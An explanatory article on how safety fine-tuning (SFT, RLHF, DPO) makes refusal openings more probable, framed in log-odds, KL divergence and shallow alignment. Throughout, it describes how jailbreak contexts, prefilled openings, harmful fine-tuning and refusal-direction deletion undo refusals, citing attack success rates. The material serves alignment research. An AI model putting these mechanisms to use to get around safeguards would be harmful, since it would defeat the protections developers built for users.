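# How safety fine-tuning makes harmful openings less likely, and when a jailbreak context overcomes it

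## How can a refusal be described as a matter of token probabilities?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece, or token, at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. A refusal is produced in the same way as any other text. When a chatbot turns a request down, words such as "I cannot" had a high probability at the start of its answer, and words such as "Sure, here's how" had a low one. Before release, developers usually give models extra training, known as safety fine-tuning, which makes refusals more likely when users ask for help with things like fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that shifts the probabilities back, so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. Researchers can measure both shifts in the same unit and examine how much of the training's effect a given prompt has to overcome.

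### From scores to sentences

Tokens are words or parts of words, often with a space attached. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through one next-token prediction with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network gives "all" a raw score, or logit, of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

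Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting 3 from the logit for "all" alone lowers its probability from 44% to just under 4%, and the probabilities of the other three words rise while keeping the same ratios to one another.

The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so an opening with a 1% chance turns up about once in a hundred tries. Either way, the software adds the chosen token to the context, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position.

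The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses to compute how likely a refusal is:

P(response) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 2% of the time, and a full harmful answer follows 90% of those openings. The probability of a harmful answer that starts with "Sure" is then 1.8%. A response can never be more probable than its opening, because each later token multiplies the probability by at most 1. The opening also affects the probability of every later token, so a response seldom switches between complying and refusing after it starts with "Sure, here's how" or "I cannot". Most of the change from safety training is in the probabilities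 of these first few tokens.

### Base models and aligned models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in the 2025 draft of their textbook. When an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That's a reasonable prediction of what might come next on a web page, but it's useless as an answer. An aligned model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones.

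In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect instructions, pair each with a good response, and continue training the model to predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model now trains only on the response tokens. Some of the responses are refusals. One example pairs a request for a way to obtain someone's social security number with a response that starts "I'm sorry, but". Each such pair makes an apologetic opening more probable after similar requests. In an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues that Jurafsky and Martin describe, mixing just 500 safety examples into a large instruction set substantially reduced harmful answers.

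Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they have the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. In one preference pair from Jurafsky and Martin, a parent wants the chatbot to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone. The preferred response opens with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure". Supervised fine-tuning would have shown the model only the preferred response. Training on the pair also treats the rejected response as something to avoid, so it can make the compliant opening less probable as well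 as making the refusal more probable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. DPO is simpler to run because it doesn't need to generate new responses during training.

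### Log-odds

Percentages are a poor unit for adding up pushes and counter-pushes. Log-odds are a better one. The log-odds of compliance are the natural logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing:

log-odds of compliance = ln( P(comply) / P(refuse) )

When the log-odds of compliance over refusal are zero, the two are equally likely. A positive value means compliance is more likely, and a negative value means refusal is. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Safety training lowers the log-odds, and a jailbreak raises them.

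A model that complies with a request 90% of the time and otherwise refuses has 9-to-1 odds of complying, or log-odds of about +2.2 nats (ln 9). Training that subtracts 3 nats would lower the log-odds to about −0.8, which is a 31% chance of compliance. A context that added the 3 nats back would restore the original 90%.

Lowering a token's logit while leaving the others unchanged lowers its log-odds by the same amount. In the four-word example, subtracting 3 from the logit of "all" divided its odds against the other three words by e³, about 20, so its log-odds fell by 3. The same holds for a group of tokens, so if the logit of every compliant opening falls by 3 and the logits of the refusal openings stay the same, the log-odds of compliance fall by 3.

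The same step can look enormous or like nothing at all once it is back in percentages.

| Log-odds of compliance | Chance of compliance | Chance after subtracting 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| +9 | 99.99% | 99.75% |
| +6 | 99.75% | 95.3% |
| +3 | 95.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 4.7% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

The push is the same size in every row, but it changes the chance of compliance by 45 percentage points in the middle of the table and by only about a quarter of a point at either end. It would be hard to distinguish a model at −6 from one at −9 with a test of 100 harmful requests, because both would probably score zero, even though the model at −6 is 3 nats closer to complying.

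*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) also uses log-odds to measure refusal, because they spread out probabilities that are close together near 0 or 1. Its measure has the opposite sign, so a high value means a refusal is likely.

The two-outcome example also serves to introduce KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights:

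KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. The divergence of the trained model, which complies 31% of the time, from the untrained one, which complies 90% of the time, is about 1.0 nats. Swapping the two gives 0.77 nats, because the measure depends on their order. When Arditi and colleagues looked for an edit that would remove refusal and leave everything else alone, they rejected any candidate that changed next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by an average KL divergence of 0.1 or more. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, which keeps training for reward from changing the model too much.

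### Which words count as complying?

"Complying" and "refusing" each cover many possible phrasings, although we have so far treated each as a single event. Someone has to decide which phrasings belong in each class.

Refusals are easier to identify by their first token than compliant answers are. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorted the open-ended answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, by first token and found that "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers. Compliant answers had no single typical opening, and their most common first tokens were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports a similar pattern for harmless requests, where the top first token, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. "Sure" is a convenient label for a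 compliant opening, but a researcher who tracked only that word would miss most compliant answers.

For this reason many studies measure the refusal side and treat everything else as compliance. Even then one phrase is not enough. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) took the probability of "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal in a small Llama model, and had to add up two versions of it because the apostrophe comes in two forms. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled prompts. As a predictor of whether the model would refuse it was mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.764. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

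A longer list of refusal phrases helps, but only partly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* sums the probabilities of a set of phrases that includes "No,", which could just as well open a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question. A list can also miss refusals that use none of its phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits the refusals in safety-training data into the boilerplate statement and the explanation of what is wrong with the request. Training on the explanations alone kept safety at a comparable level and produced fewer refusals of innocent questions. A model trained this way might well decline without producing "I cannot".

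The alternative is a judge, usually another language model, that reads the full answer and classifies it. Arditi and colleagues used both a list of refusal phrases and a safety classifier from Meta that checked whether the answer was harmful. Their results can differ, because an answer with no refusal phrase may still be incoherent or harmless. Judges make mistakes too, which is why *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* ran several and compared the results with a small set of human labels. A judge also needs a finished text, whereas a word list can be applied to the probabilities before the model has written anything.

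The most quoted figure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer under a given attack, as scored by judges and classifiers. On 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Arditi and colleagues report rates of 0.0% for Llama-2 7B and 9.5% for Qwen 14B, an open model from Alibaba, with no attack. With greedy decoding, each request counts as a yes or no, so the rate doesn't measure how close the unsuccessful requests came to getting a harmful answer.

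Opening probabilities carry more of that information. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), five aligned models opened with a refusal with probabilities between 0.52 and 0.92. After further training on harmful examples, those probabilities fell to between 0.03 and 0.07. If every other opening counts as compliance, the log-odds of compliance rose by between 2.7 and 5.9 nats in each model. So training can realistically add or remove a push of 3 nats.

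### Base models already refuse

Some base models already tend to refuse harmful requests before any safety training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat model built on each. They used greedy decoding and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't turning everything down.

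Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their training data, since both came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and its refusals have since spread across the web. LLaMA 1 provides a check because its web data predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version moralised at length. When the experimenters pushed the base model towards refusing, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to fulfil it, which they call an "incompetent refusal".

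Contamination can't be the whole explanation, then. More likely, a base model refuses because it predicts how a conversation would go, and an assistant who receives a harmful request often says no. One reader of the post remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous. Another test reported in the same discussion fits this explanation. Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused only 13% of harmful requests under a bare "User" and "Assistant" layout. With the same weights and an added introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were of the incompetent sort.

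The exact rates deserve little weight because, as Kissane and colleagues say, small edits to the prompt can change them a lot. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a lower refusal rate in another base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the same model refused 99% of the harmful requests, and Meta's finished version refused 98%. Since both base models already refused some harmful requests, safety training raises the probability of an existing behavior.

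It is less clear whether safety training makes refusals more likely by strengthening a mechanism the base model already has. Researchers have tested this using a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activations that they can add to cause refusals or delete to prevent them. Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's direction also worked in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that training had amplified an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1 base, however, deleting it did not stop the refusals. Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from base to chat. The Gemma chat model still refused 87% of harmful requests after they deleted the base model's direction, but none after they deleted its own. They conclude that base directions transfer poorly, although deleting the base direction in their small Qwen chat model cut refusals from 85% to 13%. Models can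 refuse before safety training, but in some of them the training seems to create a new mechanism for refusal.

The term "base model" is also becoming less precise, because some models now receive safety training during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines, and training the model on them during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also moves safety training into pretraining, and the attack success rate of its base model fell from 9.89% to 1.01% before any fine-tuning. This complicates the offset, a quantity researchers would like to measure, which is the aligned model's log-probability for a token minus the base model's in the same context. If the base model has already had safety training, the offset captures only the effect of later training, so a small offset does not necessarily mean that the model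 is easy to push into complying.

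## How does safety training move probability from compliance to refusal?

In the ideal case, RLHF changes the log-odds of compliance by exactly the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing, divided by the strength of the KL penalty. This change is finite, so some chance of a harmful answer always remains. Real training runs only approximate this formula, and supervised fine-tuning works differently.

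### The ideal result of RLHF

Let π(y|x) stand for the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over the responses that π generates, and β is the price of each nat of KL divergence. The KL divergence is also an average over those responses, so both terms fit into one:

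E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

minimise E[ ln( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1 across all responses. Call their total Z(x) and divide by it. The result is a proper probability distribution:

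π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − ln Z(x). Training can't change Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the rewards. It can only reduce the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula by calculus and shows that it is the only maximum.

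Taking logarithms gives the offset for a whole response, measured from the reference model:

ln π\*(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) = r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x)

Comparing a compliant response with a refusal removes Z(x), because it is the same for both:

change in log-odds of compliance = ( r(comply) − r(refuse) ) / β

Suppose the reference model is a base model that complies with a harmful request 9 times out of 10. The reward is 0 for any refusal and −2 for any compliant answer, and β is 0.2. The log-odds of compliance start at +2.2 and change by −2/0.2 = −10, to −7.8. The chance of compliance falls from 90% to about 0.04%.

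A reward gap of 2 is less lopsided than this result suggests. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a labeller prefers one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 2, labellers would prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The trained model refuses 99.96% of the time because β is small, as the same example shows with other values:

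| β | Change in log-odds | Log-odds afterwards | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | −4 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 0.2 | −10 | −7.8 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | −20 | −17.8 | 0.000002% |

The reference model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the full offset from the base model is the change from supervised fine-tuning plus the change from RLHF. The supervised fine-tuning part can be large. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's log-odds of compliance by about 5.9 nats, if we treat its refusal rates as probabilities for a single request.

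### Why some chance of compliance remains

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so the formula multiplies a harmful answer's original probability by a positive number, however low the reward. A reference model with a softmax output gives every possible response some probability, so the ideal trained model does too.

The KL penalty keeps the ideal model from refusing every time. In the running example, a model that always refused would earn a reward of 0 and have a KL penalty of 0.46052. The ideal model complies 0.04% of the time, and its KL penalty plus the reward it loses by complying comes to 0.46044, which is slightly lower. When the probability of complying is already near zero, reducing it further adds more to the KL penalty than to the reward.

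Reducing a response's probability to exactly zero would require an infinitely negative reward or a different kind of target distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe such a distribution for a chatbot that must never curse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It sets the probability of every response containing a curse to zero, then rescales the probabilities of the other responses so they sum to 1.

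### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the ideal solution as an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. In the running example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 for compliance. The reward counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 against it, so the resulting odds are about 1 to 2,450.

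This interpretation explains the purpose of the KL penalty. If training maximised reward alone, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if thousands of others were nearly as good. For a harmful request, it might give the same stock refusal every time. With the penalty, two responses that earn the same reward keep their original probability ratio. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends the idea beyond RLHF, treating alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people want.

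It also means the base model's prior still affects the odds of compliance after training. If the base model had complied with the request only 10% of the time, the same reward and β would have brought the log-odds to −12.2 instead of −7.8. A jailbreak context would then have to add 4.4 more nats to reach even odds.

### From whole responses to single tokens

A reward model usually scores a finished response, but a language model has to choose a token at a time. To see what the ideal model does at each position, we need the value of an unfinished response. Let s be the prompt plus everything written so far. Its soft value is:

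V(s) = β · ln( average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might finish s )

The soft value is close to the average reward of those endings when β is large, and close to the reward of the best one when β is small. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the reference model is enough to calculate these values, so in principle one could work out the ideal model without training it.

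Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the token-level version of the solution. When the reward comes only at the end of a response, the offset on a token a that leads to another position is:

ln π\*(a|s) − ln π_ref(a|s) = ( V(s followed by a) − V(s) ) / β

A token's offset is the soft value after that token minus the soft value before it, all divided by β. Both values depend on the context, so the offset does too.

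If "Sure" always leads to compliance and "I cannot" always leads to refusal in the running example, the offset is −7.7 nats on "Sure" and +2.3 on "I cannot". For another prompt with the same rewards, but with which the reference model complies only 10% of the time, the offsets are −9.9 and +0.1 nats. The log-odds of compliance fall by 10 nats for both prompts, but the offset on "Sure" is 2.2 nats lower for the second, because the current position has a higher soft value when the reference model was already likely to refuse.

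How much training lowers the probability of an opening also depends on what usually follows it. Suppose that, after "Sure", the reference model goes on to refuse 2% of the time. This small chance of refusal greatly raises the soft value of "Sure", so training now lowers its log-odds against "I cannot" by only 3.9 nats. The other 6.1 nats fall on the later token at which the response commits to complying. The formula alone doesn't determine where the change falls in real models.

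A context can also change the reward itself, since the reward model scores the response together with the prompt. If a prompt makes a request look legitimate, the reward gap may shrink, which weakens the push against complying. A fixed offset is therefore an approximation even in theory, and only experiments can show how accurate it is.

Some evidence suggests that real training assigns credit to individual tokens in this way. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, with preferences between whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the level of the position. When they calculated the offset on each token, the wrong details stood out, while most other tokens kept similar values. The demonstration is qualitative, uses only a few examples, and concerns factual errors rather than refusals.

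### What supervised fine-tuning and DPO do at each step

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a demonstrated response, without using a reward. Each training step pushes the demonstrated token's logit up in proportion to how far its probability is below 100%, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. If "I" has a 10% chance and "Sure" has 90%, a demonstration that begins with "I" pushes the logit for "I" up by 0.9 units and the logit for "Sure" down by 0.9. Once "I" reaches 99%, the pushes shrink to 0.01.

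As Fan explains, supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the distribution of the demonstrations. Training on refusals makes them more likely, and compliance becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1. If every demonstration for a certain kind of request is a refusal, the target probability of compliance is zero. There is no β to set a stopping point, so the model never reaches zero only because training ends first.

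DPO starts from the ideal RLHF solution and solves it for the reward. The reward of a response is β times its offset, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this into the Bradley–Terry model, where the prompt term cancels, and train the language model to predict the labellers' choices. For a pair in which the refusal won, the loss to minimise is:

loss = −ln σ( β · [ offset(refusal) − offset(compliance) ] )

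Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts log-odds into a probability. Each update pushes the log-probability of the refusal up and that of the compliant response down. The two pushes have the same weight, which is largest when the model ranks the compliant response above the refusal.

At the start of training both offsets are zero, and the weight is 0.5 (leaving aside a constant factor of β). With β at 0.2, the weight falls to 0.12 when the margin between the offsets reaches 10 nats. The running example settles here because the 88% of labels that favour the refusal raise the margin with a weight of 0.12, the 12% that favour compliance lower it with a weight of 0.88, and the two effects cancel.

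If all the labellers prefer the refusal, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. Labellers are most likely to agree about the most blatantly harmful requests, so for those the length of training may matter more than β.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, which can grow even when both become less probable. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked the average log-probability of 500 examples while models trained on pairs of better and worse code. The preferred answers stayed about as probable as before under supervised fine-tuning, but both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable under DPO.

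### When both probabilities move together

A model uses the same weights to produce refusals and compliant answers, so a change that lowers the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement and work out when it happens in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in which to change the weights to raise it fastest. Write g_r for the gradient of the refusal and g_c for that of the compliant response. After one small DPO step, the changes are approximately:

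change in ln π(refusal) = C · ( ‖g_r‖² − g_r · g_c )

change in ln π(compliance) = C · ( g_r · g_c − ‖g_c‖² )

C is a positive number that depends on the step size, β and the weight on the pair. The product g_r · g_c measures how far the two gradients overlap. If the overlap is small, the refusal becomes more probable and the compliant response less so. If it is larger than one of the squared lengths, both move the same way. These numbers, in units of C, show the possibilities:

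| Squared length, refusal | Squared length, compliance | Overlap | Change in refusal | Change in compliance | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The margin grows in every row, so each one is an improvement under DPO's objective. But in the second row the refusal becomes less probable, and in the third the harmful response becomes more probable.

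Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on pairs of summaries, and under DPO the chosen and rejected summaries tended to become less probable together. In a smaller test, they trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two candidate answers were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more probable. When both words were followed by the same ending, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct answer as a whole became less probable, and a longer ending made the drop larger. The effect comes mostly from tokens the two answers share, so a refusal and a compliant answer that differ from the first word should be less affected than two answers with nearly the same wording.

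Preference training can make a model refuse less often when both responses in a pair are refusals. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt they generated two responses, ranked refusals above non-refusals, and used another model to break ties. The models were already fairly cautious, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. If these rates are treated as probabilities, Llama's log-odds of compliance rose by about 1.8 nats.

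Training a model to prefer one negative answer over another can make a positive answer more likely. In a toy experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The model represents each token as a vector, and the update moves along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

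This failure can be avoided. Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in each pair were. Training on only the least similar 5% of pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. DPO on a separate set of responses labelled by human raters didn't cause the problem either. The problem therefore seems to come mainly from pairs that are too similar, which a developer can filter out.

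The preferred response can lose probability even without entanglement. In their work on the token-level formula, Rafailov and colleagues show that responses typical of the reference model must lose log-probability on average whenever training changes the model at all. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses typical of it.

The effect on safety depends on where the lost probability goes. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* attributes its result to a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability to whichever output was most likely before the update. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that analyses the effect, attributes the difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning to the fact that DPO explicitly lowers the probability of rejected answers. For a harmful request, the output that becomes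 more likely could be a different refusal, which would be harmless, or a compliant answer that appeared in none of the preference pairs.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula describes the solution to the RLHF objective, but a training run may stop before reaching it. Fan notes that practical RLHF algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective. The network may also be unable to represent the solution. Bai and colleagues found that average reward in RLHF runs grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, which Korbak and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain.

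Earlier training can also have a lasting effect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that the safety gains persisted. The penalty for moving away from the starting point can't explain this, because the same penalty applied in the first stage, which changed the models much more.

The formula divides the reward gap by β, so a small β magnifies errors in the reward model. In the running example, an error of 0.5 in the reward gap would shift the log-odds by 2.5 nats. Such errors are likely, since the people who supply the labels often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects.

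RLHF also learns only from responses that the model generates. At the ideal 0.04%, a compliant answer would turn up about once in 2,450 samples. Long before the probability falls that low, most batches contain no compliant answer to penalise, which leaves little signal for reducing compliance further. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a fixed dataset avoid this problem, but they train only on the responses in that dataset.

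The bigger gap is that the derivation gives the best response probabilities only for prompts in the training data. For a prompt unlike any of them, the objective sets no target, and the offset depends on how the network generalizes from more familiar prompts. Jailbreak contexts are often prompts of this kind. When one succeeds, it may have overcome an offset of 10 nats, or the offset for that prompt may have been only 3 nats.

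### Does safety training remove anything?

Many researchers describe safety training as shifting probability among behaviors a model was already capable of. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue that a model can still produce harmful content after training, that training only makes this content less likely, and that a suitable trigger can bring it back.

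In the ideal case they are right, because two compliant answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. In the running example, the 0.04% of responses that still comply would be exactly as detailed and competent as the 90% that complied before. If the rewards differ, the ratio changes, but this is still a reweighting. For example, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's newer training method, which rewards safe and helpful answers instead of flat refusals, moved probability from more severe to less severe kinds of harm.

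Shida and colleagues offer thinner evidence for real models. The idea comes from studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is a different kind of training. In their own experiment, they tested one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and found that combinations of known jailbreak techniques worked on more categories of harm than a single technique did. This shows that the model could still produce harmful answers, but not that training had left the underlying ability untouched.

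Compliance returns easily, which is a better reason to believe that the ability survives. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, further training on harmful examples was enough to make compliant openings likely again. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned to stop refusing, which complied with 19 of 20 harmful prompts. Its refusal direction was still there, and its internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so the fine-tuning had changed how the model acted on this distinction without erasing it.

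"Redistribution" seems too weak a word for how safety training produces refusal, because training can apparently add something to a network even when it removes nothing. The same work found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B hardly separated harmful from harmless requests internally, and concluded that models without safety training never learn to. Du and colleagues also found signs that training had built a new refusal mechanism in some models.

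The claim that safety training redistributes probability can also become trivial, because a softmax gives every possible text some probability and so any change counts as redistribution. The practical questions are how many nats separate a harmful answer from a likely one and whether a prompt can close that gap. To keep a model from having a capability at all, developers have to stop it from forming, for example by removing harmful material from the pretraining data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), this looks more effective against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

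## Where in the response does the change fall, and why there?

In models that answer straight away, safety training changes the first few tokens of a response far more than the rest. Once a harmful answer has started, the aligned model predicts each next token much as its base model would. Researchers call this shallow alignment. The ideal RLHF solution doesn't concentrate the change in the first few tokens, so the cause is probably how training proceeds.

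### Measuring the change at each token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They fed these answers, token by token, to an aligned model and to its base model, and compared the two predictions at every position k:

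KL at position k = KL( π_aligned( · | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ ) ‖ π_base( · | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ ) )

Here x is the instruction and y is the harmful answer. Both models receive the same text, so the divergence measures how far training changed the prediction at each token. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

This measure shows where the change falls better than it shows how large the change is. It weights each outcome by the aligned model's probability, so once the model almost always refuses, lowering the odds of compliance further barely changes the result. In the running example, the base model complies 90% of the time. If training lowers the log-odds at the opening by 5 nats, the KL divergence there is 1.96 nats. If training lowers them by 10 or 20 nats, it is 2.30 nats in both cases. A high peak at the first token could therefore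 come from a moderate offset or a very large one.

Later measurements show the same pattern. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, report that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B is about 1.8 nats at the start of the response and falls to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models tuned on telecoms data with their unaligned base models, using unsafe telecoms prompts. The divergence was again high over the first few tokens and then fell quickly.

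A divergence of half a nat is still a change, so "shallow" is a matter of degree. If training raised the chance of switching to a refusal at some position from 1% to 22%, the divergence there would be about 0.5 nats. A change in wording that didn't affect refusal could produce the same divergence.

### How much does the opening settle?

Aligned models start their refusals in very few ways. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests, and the chat version of Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful queries, and every refusal began with the token "I".

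The pattern holds in newer small models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that "I" opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. For Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other answers. In the Llama model, seeing "I" as the first token multiplies the odds that the response is a refusal by about 59, which is 4.1 nats of evidence.

That is only a correlation, but Qi and colleagues also ran an experiment. They began a base model's response with the opening words of a refusal and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether the result was harmful.

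| Opening fixed in advance | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no fixed opening, the aligned versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time, so a five-word opening made a base model look about as safe as its chat version. If we treat these rates as probabilities, the best opening lowered the log-odds of compliance by 4.6 nats in Llama and 6.4 in Gemma. "I apologize" alone lowered them less, perhaps because people often apologise and then help anyway.

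The base models must have learned from ordinary text that a sentence starting "I cannot" is rarely followed by instructions. Safety training can therefore make such openings likely and leave the rest of the response to what the base model already learned. The experiment shows that this shortcut would work, but not that real safety training uses it.

Attempts to undo safety training provide more direct evidence. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The loss, its gradient, and the divergence from the model before fine-tuning were all largest on the first few tokens. Six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, an increase in log-odds of about 6.2 nats.

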